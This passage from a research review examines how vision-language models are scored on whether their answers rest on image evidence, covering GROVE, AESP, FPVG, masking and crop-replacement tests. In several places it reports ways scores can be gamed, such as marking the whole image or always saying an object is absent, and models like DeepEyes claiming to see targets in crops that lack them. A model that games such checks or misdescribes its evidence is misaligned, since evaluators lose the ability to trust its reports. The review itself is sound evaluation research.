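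One-to-one matching also stops a model from raising its score by marking everything. When Wang and colleagues trained their model for TreeBench, they first rewarded it for having at least one good box for each annotated object, and it learned to list as many boxes as it could. They then added a term that lowers the reward for boxes that match nothing. That term would not penalize a model for repeating a correct box ten times, since every copy matches. One-to-one matching leaves nine of the ten copies unmatched, so Sm is 0.1.

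Some questions have no valid evidence because they ask about something that is not in the picture. For these, Sm is 1 if the model marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

GROVE then raises any score below 0.1 to 0.1 and takes the geometric mean of the two:

S′a = max(Sa, 0.1)

S′m = max(Sm, 0.1)

score = √(S′a × S′m)

The benchmark result is the average of these scores over all questions, usually multiplied by 100. Without the floor, every wrong answer would score 0, however good its mask was. With the floor, a wrong answer with a mask score of 0.75 gets √(0.1 × 0.75), or 0.27. A right answer with a mask score of 0.15 gets √(1 × 0.15), or 0.39. The correct answers with poor masks about the stained-glass windows scored 34 to 43 out of 100, and the wrong answers with good masks about the blue vehicle scored 27 to 31.

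GROVE also gives different average scores to the two versions of the ten-question example. If the five right answers and five perfect masks are for the same questions, five responses score 1 and five score 0.1, for an average of 0.55. If they are for different questions, every response scores √(1 × 0.1), so the average is 0.32.

Because of the floor, the scale starts at 10 rather than 0. This is why UGround-7B, for example, got a GROVE score of 11.8 even though it answered under 1% of questions correctly and had a mean mask score of 7.2. Scores also depend on the floor chosen. When Nasr Azadani and colleagues lowered it to 0.01, the ranking of the models stayed the same but the best score fell from 45.5 to 35.9. GROVE is more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how often a system is right.

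As with IoU, valid evidence that the annotators did not mark earns no credit. The model that counted the bird's legs from their reflection in the pond would get 0.32 for its correct answer.

### Results on VISTAQA

VISTAQA has 1,157 questions about everyday photographs, driving scenes, robot workspaces, science diagrams and geometric figures, and 314 of the questions have no valid evidence. Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested 14 systems. Five were pipelines that combined a general-purpose VLM with SAM 3, and they did better than every model built specifically for grounding or segmentation. The table shows the five pipelines and the best of the other systems, VRT-RL.

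| System | Correct answers (%) | Mean mask score | GROVE, all questions | GROVE, questions with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Thinking + SAM 3 | 61.0 | 42.0 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B + SAM 3 | 53.2 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B + SAM 3 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 42.7 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 + SAM 3 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + SAM 3 | 62.3 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| VRT-RL | 36.3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 32.1 |

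The best score, 45.5, is about two-fifths of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Gemini 3 Flash gave the most correct answers but came last among the pipelines. About 25 points of its mean mask score of 35.0 came from the questions with no valid evidence. It scored 92.0 on those questions because it usually, and correctly, left the image unmarked. On the other 843 questions, its mask score was 13.8.

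A model can leave the image unmarked without detecting that the thing in question is missing. Across all 14 systems, 14.7% of responses to questions with no valid evidence marked nothing and correctly identified the thing as missing, while 21.8% marked nothing but gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered only 40.8% of these questions correctly.

A useless strategy would also score well on these questions. A system that always replied that the image did not contain the answer, and never marked anything, would score 1 on the 314 questions without evidence and 0.1 on the rest. Its GROVE score would be 34.4, higher than that of any tested system that did not use SAM 3. The overall ranking depends heavily on the questions without evidence. Qwen3-VL-4B ranks second overall but fourth on questions with evidence, where GPT-5.4 without extended thinking moves up from fourth to second.

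For the pipelines, GROVE measures the VLM and SAM 3 together, so a pipeline loses points if the VLM describes the right object but SAM 3 marks the wrong one. Nasr Azadani and colleagues saw SAM 3 make such mistakes when they used it to build the benchmark. It often failed to pick out a particular object from a written description, or a small structure such as part of a cell, and annotators had to redraw the masks.

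*Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* reports a test meant to separate the two sources of error for a different segmenter, UniPixel-3B. Given human-written descriptions of the evidence for 100 video questions, the segmenter produced masks that scored 44.7 out of 100 on a measure that averages overlap and outline accuracy. With descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the masks scored 25.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the VLM's failure to identify the right evidence. The 19-point gap supports them, but this segmenter's masks were poor even with human descriptions. Nobody has published the same test for SAM 3 on VISTAQA, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall there is due to the VLMs.

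These results are also for models from early 2026 and before. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but the leaderboard on Nasr Azadani and colleagues' project page lists the same 14 systems as the paper, so we don't know how well the newest models would do.

### Does the evidence support the model's own answer?

All of these scores compare the model's answer with the correct answer and the marked region with the annotated one, but none compares the marked region with the model's answer. For example, a model could answer that an aerial photograph shows ten storage tanks but mark only nine. The answer may be right and the location score high, even though the marked tanks support an answer of nine.

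Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering*, test this directly with a set of rules called the Answer-Evidence Support Protocol (AESP). A program first counts how many annotated objects of the relevant kind the model's regions cover. It then checks whether that number agrees with what the model said:

- **Existence.** "Yes" has support if the regions cover at least one object of the kind in question. "No" has support if they cover none.
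- **Counting.** A number has support if the regions cover exactly that many objects.
- **Comparison.** If the question is whether there are more tennis courts than basketball courts, "yes" has support if the regions cover more tennis courts than basketball courts, and "no" has support otherwise. The rules for "fewer" and "equal" follow the same pattern.

These rules don't use the correct answer. If a picture shows four planes and a model answers "three" and marks three of them, its answer counts as supported even though it is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately, along with the share of questions for which the model's answer was both correct and supported.

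Their benchmark, G-RSVQA, has 15,027 questions about aerial and satellite images: 8,592 on existence, 4,275 on counting and 2,160 on comparison. For the support scores, they left out 5,328 existence questions whose correct answer is "no", because those images contain no object for a region to cover. Four of the seven models tested had these results on the remaining 9,699 questions.

| Model | Correct answers with support (%) | All answers with support (%) | Right and supported (%) |
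|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 80.1 | 63.8 |
| GeoGround | 62.9 | 50.8 | 32.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.1 | 50.8 | 40.8 |
| GeoChat | 49.2 | 35.4 | 29.2 |

GeoChat, a model made for satellite images, did worst, with regions that failed to support 50.8% of its correct answers. One possible reason is that the researchers had to ask GeoChat for the answer and the regions in separate requests, and the second did not include the answer. They had to do the same with GeoGround. But InternVL3-8B gave its answer and regions in a single response, and the regions still failed to support about 41% of its correct answers.

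Six of the seven models had their answers supported least often on counting questions. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, with 72.4% on counting and 71.4% on comparison. Overlooking one plane makes a count wrong, but a comparison can still hold if the marked planes outnumber the marked ships. A supported count could still be wrong. GeoGround's regions matched its stated number on 28.9% of counting questions, but the number was also correct on only 6.7%, so more than three-quarters of its supported counts were wrong.

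Under AESP, a "no" counts as supported if the model marks nothing in the image, even when the object is there. A "no" can therefore be supported merely because the model missed the object. On existence questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were supported 97.5% of the time but both correct and supported only 64.6% of the time. The correct answer to every existence question in this evaluation is "yes", so in the roughly 33% of cases where the answer was supported but wrong, the model must have answered "no" and marked nothing.

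The rule for deciding what a region covers is also very loose. An object counts as covered if the centre of its annotated box lies inside any of the model's regions, so a single box around the whole image covers every object. The number of covered objects then always equals the true number, and every correct answer counts as supported. A model that always drew this box would score 100% on the measure where GeoChat scored 49.2%, without locating anything.

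Guo and colleagues also report how well individual boxes match the annotated ones at an IoU of 0.5, which would reveal such a model. By that measure, even Qwen3-VL-8B found only 10% of the annotated objects, although 80% of its answers had support. The difference could arise because objects in aerial images are often tiny, which makes an IoU of 0.5 hard to reach, and because one ship is enough to support a "yes". But large boxes that each cover several objects would produce the same pattern. Requiring a separate box for each object, as GROVE does with masks, would rule out such boxes for counting questions.

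### One picture under three rules

The rules can score the same response differently. Suppose an aerial photograph shows four planes of equal size, which together cover a small part of the image, and the question is how many planes there are. The table shows how each rule would score five possible responses. NExT-GQA's rule is for video, so it is adapted here to require that the answer is right and that at least half of the marked *area* lies on the planes.

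| Answer | Marked region | NExT-GQA's rule, applied to area | GROVE | AESP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | each of the four planes | pass | 1.00 | supported |
| four | three of the planes | pass | 0.87 | not supported |
| four | the whole image | fail | 0.32 | supported |
| three | three of the planes | fail | 0.27 | supported |
| four | four hangars | fail | 0.32 | not supported |

GROVE is more useful to a developer checking whether a model finds the right objects, because it gives little credit for marking the whole image. Someone who has to check the count from the marked planes should find AESP more useful, because in the second row the answer is right but the evidence supports a different number. AESP alone is a poor guide to whether to accept an answer, since it passes the wrong count in the fourth row. MM-GCoT's consistency measure does not score single responses, and SMuDGE does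 not apply because the answer is not printed in the picture.

No score in the table depends on how the model reached its answer, so a model that counted the planes and one that remembered the photograph would score the same for the same response. Xiao and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they gave FrozenBiLM only frames from outside the labelled stretches of video. Its accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 69.1% with frames from the whole video. Detecting the problem requires changing what the model sees and asking the question again.

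## Testing whether an answer depends on the evidence

A model can draw a perfect box around an apple and still guess the apple's colour from the wording of the question. GQA, the dataset of questions generated from scene graphs, came with an early measure meant to tell grounded reasoning from guessing, which Hudson and Manning called the grounding score. It applies to models that use attention and adds up their attention on the regions that the question or answer refers to. If a model asked about the apple on the white table gives 50% of its attention to the apple, 30% to the table and 20% to everything else, it scores 80%.

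The two best models in Hudson and Manning's tests scored 78.5% and 82.2%, yet they answered only 49.7% and 54.1% of the questions correctly. The score also depends on which image features the model receives. It was only 43% when the features described coarse areas of the image instead of detected objects.

A high grounding score means that the model attended to the right objects, but it can still lose that information before it produces an answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that VLMs often focus on the right evidence in their deeper layers and still answer wrongly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which a model attends to the right part of an image but gives that part the wrong attribute in its text.

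How well attention shows what an answer depends on varies with the model. Reich and colleagues cite experiments in *VisFIS*, by Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), where attention and leaving out one object at a time were the two most faithful measures for a 2018 model called UpDn. That may not hold for newer models, which have many layers of attention. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audited the heatmaps of medical VLMs in three ways. It checked whether each heatmap overlapped the annotated box more than control boxes elsewhere, compared the heatmaps with radiologists' outlines, and blocked out one patch of the image at a time, 256 times per image, to find the patches that affected the output. Every VLM failed at least one check, while simpler classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

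Changing the input tests whether an answer depends on the evidence without interpreting attention. If removing an apple from the image leaves the answer unchanged, the answer did not depend on the apple, even if the model attended to it strongly.

### The FPVG test

Reich and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). It suits models that receive an image as a list of detected objects, because a tester can delete objects from the list without painting over any pixels. The tester asks the same question three times:

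1. with all the objects;
2. with only the relevant objects, according to the annotations;
3. with only the irrelevant objects.

The answer passes if the model repeats it in step 2 and changes it in step 3:

pass = (answer 1 = answer 2) and (answer 1 ≠ answer 3)

Suppose the apple on the white table is green, and the relevant objects are the apple and the table.

| All objects | Apple and table only | Everything else | Correct? | FPVG |
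|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | red | yes | pass |
| yellow | yellow | red | no | pass |
| green | green | green | yes | fail |
| green | red | red | yes | fail |

An answer can pass the test and still be wrong, as in the second row, where the model relied on the apple but misjudged its colour. In the third row, the model answers "green" whether or not the apple is visible, so step 2 alone would have been misleading. A model that ignores images always repeats its answer in step 2, and only step 3 detects this. In the last row, the answer changed when the irrelevant objects were removed, which suggests that the model was relying on them.

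Reich and colleagues ran the test on GQA with models published between 2018 and 2022. These models are much older than today's VLMs, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Type | Correct (%) | Passed FPVG (%) | Correct but failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | attention in several steps | 59.2 | 22.6 | 43.8 |
| UpDn | attention over objects | 58.0 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| OSCAR+ | pre-trained transformer | 70.0 | 26.4 | 49.6 |
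| MMN | modular transformer | 68.2 | 28.2 | 46.3 |
| DFOL | partly symbolic | 57.5 | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | UpDn trained on evidence annotations | 60.0 | 32.6 | 39.6 |
| VLR | symbolic | 57.4 | 36.2 | 32.8 |

OSCAR+ was the most accurate, but about 71% of its correct answers failed the test. It still answered 50.2% of the questions correctly when given only irrelevant objects. The symbolic model, VLR, which follows an explicit series of steps over the objects, passed most often despite its modest accuracy. Part of the gap between OSCAR+ and the others may come from its object detector, which the other models in the table did not use. When Reich and colleagues gave UpDn the same image features as OSCAR+, its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 33.2%.

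Models were right more often when they passed FPVG, especially on unfamiliar questions. Reich and colleagues used a version of GQA whose test questions are distributed differently from the training questions, so guesses learned in training work less well. On these questions, UpDn gave 0.77 correct answers for every wrong one when it passed FPVG and 0.43 when it failed. On test questions that resembled the training set, the ratios were closer, at 1.35 and 1.11.

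FPVG builds on two older measures, which use the probability *p* that the model gives to its original answer:

sufficiency = *p*(whole image) − *p*(important regions only)

comprehensiveness = *p*(whole image) − *p*(important regions removed)

If *p* is 0.90 with the whole image, 0.85 with the important regions alone and 0.30 without them, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The important regions are usually identified by a method that explains the model, such as a heatmap, whereas FPVG takes its relevant objects from human annotation.

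Ying and colleagues used these measures to group 4 million predictions by how faithful their explanations were. For the most faithful explanations, the answer had about a 90% chance of being right if the explanation matched human annotation as closely as possible, and about 12.5% if it matched as poorly as possible. For unfaithful explanations, the match with human annotation had essentially no relationship with correctness. The data came from UpDn and computer-generated scenes, and the relationship may not be causal. Still, the result is a good reason to test whether an answer depends on a region before treating a well-placed region as a sign that the answer is right.

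### Blank and mismatched images

Most current VLMs receive image patches instead of a list of objects, so researchers change the image itself. Each of the common changes rules out a different explanation for a correct answer.

| Change | What the change isolates |
|---|---|
| Blank or missing image | whether the model can answer from the question alone |
| Image from another question | whether the model needs this picture or merely some picture |
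| Evidence masked | whether the model needs this region |
| Another region of equal size masked | how much harm any mask does |
| Evidence edited to call for a different answer | whether the answer follows what the region shows |

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) used the first two changes to test three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One was the original model, and other researchers had trained the remaining two on medical questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Of those two, one was trained on text alone and the other on questions with images. Zafar and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each question with its own image, with a plain grey image and with an image from another question in the same benchmark. The table gives the results for VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images.

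| Version | Correct, own image (%) | Correct, grey image (%) | Correct, another image (%) | Answers changed by another image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 44 | 45 | 43 |
| Trained on text | 63 | 51 | 49 | 42 |
| Trained with images | 63 | 44 | 46 | 29 |

The two trained versions have the same accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would miss that the one trained on text kept 51 of its 63 points without the image. Some of the 51 must come from luck, since a model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes/no question such as "Is the liver normal?"

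The last column is harder to interpret because it counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Zafar and colleagues conclude from the 29% that training with images made the model less dependent on them. But the image-trained version lost more accuracy than the text-trained one, both with a grey image (19 points against 12) and with another question's image (17 against 14). The text-trained version changed 42 answers, with a net loss of 14 correct ones, while the image-trained version changed 29, with a net loss of 17. The image-trained version may therefore have made fewer changes only because it made fewer that had no net effect on accuracy.

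The samples are also small. The difference between 51% and 44% is seven questions. On PathVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, the text-trained version scored higher with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of the wrong images to 5 points in favour of the right ones.

Zafar and colleagues also examined the models' written responses. In one case, they replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The image-trained version responded that a chest X-ray could not show whether the liver was normal. The text-trained version also identified the image as a chest X-ray, but it described a liver of normal size and shape and answered that it was normal. Overall, the three versions made specific claims about the image in 68–74% of their responses. More than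 half of the answers with such claims stayed the same when the researchers supplied the wrong image.

### Masking the evidence

A model that fails when given a blank image must use the picture, but it may need only a rough impression of the scene. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested this mainly with POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. Seven open models answered 94–98% of the questions correctly with the normal pictures and 50–57% without any, which is close to chance. With three-quarters of the picture blacked out, they still got 76–81% right.

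Lan and colleagues tested whether the models needed to see the object in question by hiding it for questions whose correct answer was "yes". They used one program to locate the object and another to trace its outline, then blacked out either its exact shape or the whole box around it. The models still answered "yes" 67–94% of the time with the shape blacked out and 44–84% of the time with the box blacked out. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell only from 99% before masking to 94% with the shape hidden and 84% with the box hidden.

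Lan and colleagues attribute the remaining "yes" answers to the surrounding scene, since a player on a baseball field probably has a glove. But blacking out the glove's exact shape leaves a silhouette at the end of the player's arm, which is also good evidence of a glove. Blacking out the whole box removes the silhouette but also hides some of the surroundings, so the larger drop could come from either change.

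Lan and colleagues did not mask a control region of equal size, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from losing the object and how much from having a black patch in the picture. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes such a control in its tests of DLR, a model with a component that picks out regions of the image while the model reasons. On V\* Bench, which tests whether models can find details in high-resolution images, DLR answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. Masking randomly chosen regions lowered this to 77.7%, and masking an equal number of the regions DLR had attended to lowered it to 36.5%. Masking itself therefore explains only a small part of the 47-point drop.

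Random regions are a weak control, though, because many contain only background. This comparison would not reveal whether hiding any prominent object disrupts the model's answers. Masking a different object of the same size, or a region right beside the evidence, would be a stricter control.

Researchers can also mask an image gradually. *Saliency-R1* (2026) ranks pixels by importance with a heatmap, removes the top 5%, 15% and 30%, and measures how likely the model still is to give its original response. It rescales the log-likelihood of that response so that the original image scores 1 and a blank one scores 0. If the log-likelihood is −0.2 with the original image, −1.2 with a blank one and −0.9 after masking, the score is 0.3. A reverse test starts from a blank image and adds the same pixels back. A good heatmap produces a low score in the first test and a high score in the second.

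### Evidence that should change the answer

Editing the evidence is a more demanding test than hiding it, because the model has to give a new correct answer. VQAv2, the general-purpose dataset, uses an early version of this idea. As Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, it pairs similar photographs that have different answers to the same question. In one pair, the question is what colour the fire hydrant is, and it is red in one photograph and black in the other. A model that always guesses "red" gets one of them wrong. But the photographs also differ in other ways, so a model that gets both right may have relied on something other than the hydrant.

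Lan and colleagues made a closer comparison by having Google's Gemini 3 replace the object in the picture with an unrelated one. This changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no" when a model is asked whether the original object is there. Six models still answered "yes" between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the time. The models can no longer recognize the original object from its silhouette, although a "yes" would still be right if the edit missed a second copy of the object.

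An answer can also change for the wrong reason. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* therefore measures which answer the evidence makes more likely. Its benchmark, CROSS-Bench, has 28,000 problems with two to five possible answers each, and 960 of them come with a full set of altered evidence. The systems receive observations read from the image, such as the colour of an umbrella, and the researchers compare the probability of each answer with and without them. An observation of the wrong person's umbrella should have no effect. If the question and the observation both switch from the boy's blue umbrella to the woman's red one, the observation should make "red" more likely instead of "blue".

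Suppose a system gives "blue" a probability of 0.40 and "red" 0.30 before it receives any observation. The observation of the boy's umbrella raises "blue" to 0.70, an increase of 0.30. When the question and the observation both move to the woman's umbrella, "red" is at 0.51 and "blue" at 0.46. Two measures describe the result:

transfer = increase for the new answer / original increase = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

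leakage = increase left with the old answer / original increase = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20

Transfer cannot exceed 1. Both measures cover only the problems on which the original observation helped by more than one percentage point.

The study compares several ways of feeding the same observations to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 64.9% of the 960 problems correctly without them. A method that placed no constraints on how the observations affected the answer reached 84.6%, but with a transfer of 0.07 and a leakage of 0.66. RIVET, the study's own method, tracks which object each observation came from. It was slightly less accurate, at 83.3%, but had a transfer of 0.65 and a leakage of 0.21. The unconstrained method's answers did depend on the evidence, since accuracy rose by almost 20 points, but they usually still favoured the old answer when the evidence supported a new one.

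A result from a single system supports the same point. When the researchers shuffled the links between RIVET's observations and the objects they came from, its accuracy on the full test set fell only from 71.3% to 71.0%, compared with 66.3% for the model without observations. Transfer fell from 0.65 to 0.30. RIVET kept nearly all the accuracy it had gained from the observations, even though they were no longer matched to their objects.

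In Transfer, the question changes along with the evidence, but the starting probabilities come from the original question, so some of the shift towards "red" could be a reaction to the new question. A second test addresses this by keeping the new question fixed and changing only the evidence. RIVET raised the log-probability of the supported answer by an average of 0.229 with matching evidence, but by only 0.022 with evidence about the wrong object or role. The approach needs a fixed list of answers and a known link between each piece of evidence and the answer it supports, so it does not extend easily to open-ended questions.

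### Answers that come before the evidence

Another way to test dependence is to delay the evidence. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used 93 scenes split into layers, with the background on one layer and each object on its own. The stacked layers reproduce the original picture exactly. Annotators wrote 300 questions and recorded which layers support each answer.

In one condition, the models saw the whole picture and all its layers, and had to answer a question and list the layers that supported the answer. Eleven open models answered correctly 58.7% of the time on average, but got both the answer and the list right only 9.0% of the time. The list had to match the annotation exactly, so omitting one layer of four counted as a complete failure. F1, which gives partial credit, averaged 0.49. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 88.3% of answers right, 52.1%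 of lists right, and both right 47.4% of the time. If its answers and lists were unrelated, both would be right about 46% of the time, so a right answer was very weak evidence of a right list.

A model can state its evidence by listing layers, but Teja and colleagues acknowledge that the list need not reflect what the model used. They test dependence in other conditions, where the layers arrive one at a time over a conversation. If a model gives the correct answer before the required layer arrives, that layer cannot have produced the answer. In the conditions that split up the picture but not the question, the open models gave 39.3% of their correct answers too early. Across all seven conditions where the measure applies, the share was nearly three in ten. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 27.3% of its correct answers too early in the picture-only conditions.

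These early answers show how often a good guess is enough, but they overstate how often the evidence is irrelevant. The instructions required either an answer or a clarifying question at every turn, which encourages guessing. Teja and colleagues also scored the final response, which the model gave after receiving the missing layer. A model that guesses "red" and later sees a red umbrella may well be relying on the umbrella in its final response. One could check this by sometimes supplying a blue umbrella instead and seeing whether the model drops its guess.

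### Objections to changing the image

A common objection to masking is that it makes pictures unnatural. Photographs rarely contain black rectangles, so a model that has never seen one may fail because the picture is strange, even if it did not need the hidden part. Masking a control region largely addresses this problem, and a realistic edit avoids the rectangle. Deleting objects from a list, as FPVG does, leaves no visible gap, but the remaining objects may be just as unfamiliar without their surroundings.

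Teja and colleagues found that when the open models were given only the layers that annotators had judged sufficient, accuracy fell from 60.4% with the whole picture to 45.5%. The drop was 8.1 points for questions about a single object and 22.8 points for questions about relations between objects. Accuracy was 58.7% when the models were given the layers and the whole picture together, so separating the picture into layers did not cause the drop. Because a person could still have answered from the isolated layers, the models evidently use the rest of the scene to interpret the relevant part. This weakens the second step of FPVG. A model that changes its answer when given only the apple and the table may have been relying on something irrelevant, or it may interpret those objects less reliably without their surroundings.

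Another objection is that the rest of the picture may hold the same information as the hidden part. If a tester hides the three-legged bird's legs, the model can count their reflection in the pond and correctly answer "three" again. Reich and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own test. If a question asks about the colour of a footballer's jersey and the annotation points to one player, the "irrelevant" objects still include teammates in the same jersey. The model repeats its answer in step 3 and fails FPVG, though it may have based its first answer on the right player.

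In the bird example, hiding the legs and the reflection together would show whether the model can use either one. It can if the answer changes only when both are hidden. This soon becomes impractical for a picture with many possible sources, since ten regions can be hidden in 1,024 combinations. Editing the picture is often better, particularly when the other source is the general scene. "Yes" is a reasonable guess on a baseball field when the glove is merely hidden, but it is a mistake when something else is clearly in the glove's place. The 27–63% of "yes" answers after Lan and colleagues' replacements are therefore stronger evidence than the higher figures after masking.

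Finally, an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the region. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and "no" 0.02, and the figures become 0.60 and 0.40 when the evidence is hidden. The answer is still "yes", but the model has lost most of its reason for giving it. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin:

margin = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

In the example, the margin falls from 3.9 to 0.4. In the experiments, hiding or replacing the object always reduced the margin, even though many answers stayed the same. The margins remained well above those without any image, so the models were still using the rest of the scene.

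Probabilities can also mislead, because the answer can change when the probability of the original answer hardly moves. If "green" drops from 0.400 to 0.395 while "red" rises from 0.39 to 0.41, the answer changes from green to red. Reich and colleagues found that many of UpDn's answers changed when the original answer lost less than one percentage point, which is why FPVG compares answers. It is safer to report changes in both answers and probabilities, where the model's developer gives access to the probabilities.

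Doing well on these tests also does not guarantee that a model will handle new kinds of questions. Ying and colleagues tried to predict how accurate models would be when the usual answers changed. Accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the changed ones. Adding three measures of whether the models relied on the right regions did not improve the prediction, which had a correlation of 0.852. Reich and colleagues found that well-grounded answers hold up better on unfamiliar questions, but they compared answers from the same model, so the two findings are compatible. A dependence test may therefore be more useful for deciding which of a model's answers to doubt than for choosing between models.

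## Evidence produced by cropping and zooming

In the tests so far, researchers chose which parts of a picture a model could see. Many recent VLMs select part of the picture themselves while they reason, then crop and enlarge it. This is often called "thinking with images", and it helps with small details. A VLM can divide a picture into only a limited number of patches, so software shrinks large photographs first, and a distant cart may then cover just a few patches. An enlarged crop of the cart covers many more.

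### From question to answer

Suppose a large photograph shows a street market, and the question is what colour the cart is. The record of a model's work on the question, known as a trajectory, might run as follows:

1. The model receives the photograph and the question.
2. It writes that the cart is near the fountain on the left but too small to make out, so it will zoom in.
3. It requests a crop by writing the name of a cropping tool, the number of the picture to crop, and four coordinates, such as 620, 1480, 860 and 1660, for the left, top, right and bottom edges.
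4. A separate program cuts out that rectangle, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input.
5. The model writes that the crop shows a cart with a green body.
6. It answers "green".

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe this request format in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. A model can crop in several rounds before it answers, and it can crop an earlier crop. The full photograph stays in its input throughout.

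A trajectory like this resembles an audit trail because it records, in order, the coordinates the model specified, the pixels it received and the text it generated next. The crop was in the model's input before it answered, whereas a box drawn alongside an answer may have played no part in producing it. Anyone who doubts the answer can open the crop and look for a green cart, but the crop's presence in the input doesn't prove that the model used it.

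Some earlier systems cropped or enlarged pictures while reasoning, but OpenAI's o3 popularised the approach. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, enlarge and rotate pictures as they reasoned. They reached 95.7% on V\*, the benchmark about small details in high-resolution photographs. OpenAI also warned that a model could still misread a picture after cropping it correctly. Google added a similar ability to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. As Doshi (2026) explains in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, the model writes Python code to crop the picture, and the crop is added to its input. Google reports a 5–10% improvement on most vision benchmarks, but zooming may account for only part of it because the code also lets the model calculate and draw on the picture.

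Audits of crops have focused on small open models, because researchers can read and alter their trajectories. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, appear most often. Their developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to Liu and colleagues, the scoring encouraged these models to use the cropping tool but did not check what the crops showed.

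### Whether any crop shows the target

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, call a trajectory faithful if at least one of its crops shows an object that the question mentions. They gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether any such object was clearly visible. Among trajectories that ended in a correct answer on V\*, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's were faithful.

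If GPT-4o judged the crops correctly, then whenever a model answered correctly but its crops failed the test, it must have used the full photograph or guessed. The trajectories that passed are harder to interpret, because the test measures location accuracy only loosely. If the question is whether the cart is to the left of the fountain, a crop of the cart alone passes, although it does not show where the cart is relative to the fountain.

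Liu and colleagues applied a stricter standard, asking GPT-4o whether the crops supported everything in the model's answer. On V\*, GPT-4o judged that they did for 50.0% of DeepEyes's answers and 26.2% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Human annotators put the figures at 53.6% and 37.2%, so some of the apparent failures were GPT-4o's mistakes.

### Replacing the crop

The main experiment by Liu and colleagues tests what the model's answers depend on. They replaced each crop with one from the wrong place, shifting and resizing the model's box until its IoU with the original was below 0.1, and kept the reasoning text the same. In a separate condition, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the text, such as the wrong colour for the cart.

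Wrong crops lowered DeepEyes's accuracy on V\* by 1.1 percentage points, or two questions out of 191. Mistakes in the text lowered it by 13.1 points, or 25 questions. For Pixel-Reasoner, the drops were 1.6 and 8.2 points. On HR-Bench, a benchmark of 4K and 8K images, wrong crops had no statistically detectable effect on DeepEyes's accuracy, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 9 to 13 points. Replacing the crops with random noise also had little effect.

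The comparison between crops and text is not quite fair, because the mistake inserted into the text points to a specific wrong answer, whereas a crop of a blank wall provides no help. A crop in which the cart had been repainted red would be a closer match. Even so, these models' accuracy barely depended on whether the crop showed the right place.

Hou and colleagues found much the same on V\* when they masked the crops, removed them, or replaced them with noise or another part of the picture. DeepEyes changed its answer in 5–6% of cases and Pixel-Reasoner in 1–4%. CodeV, which they had trained to make relevant crops, changed its answer in 8–10% of cases and the wording of its reasoning in 79–90%. They conclude that CodeV genuinely relies on its crops. Its reasoning does seem to react to them, but about nine in ten of its answers stayed the same. They observed that it often reasoned in text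 instead or answered directly.

### Whether the model describes the crop truthfully

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as faithful if what it writes agrees with what the crop shows. A model that crops to a wall and reports that the crop contains no cart is faithful by this definition, even though the crop is useless.

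Zhao and colleagues ran each model on V\* up to its first crop request. They then supplied either a crop centred on the target, a random crop without it, or a plain grey or black image, and a judge model checked whether the next reasoning step described the target as visible. They trained FaithTwI themselves.

| Model | Claims to see the target in a random crop without it (%) | Claims to see it in a grey image (%) | Denies seeing it in a crop that shows it (%) |
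|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 97.6 | 1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9 | 95.3 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 0.5 | 87.9 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |

DeepEyes almost always reports that the target is visible, whether or not the crop contains it, while CodeV nearly always reports that it is not. On an equal mix of crops with and without the target, DeepEyes was right 50.0% of the time and CodeV 55.2%, which is roughly chance level. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.6% of a sample of these responses.

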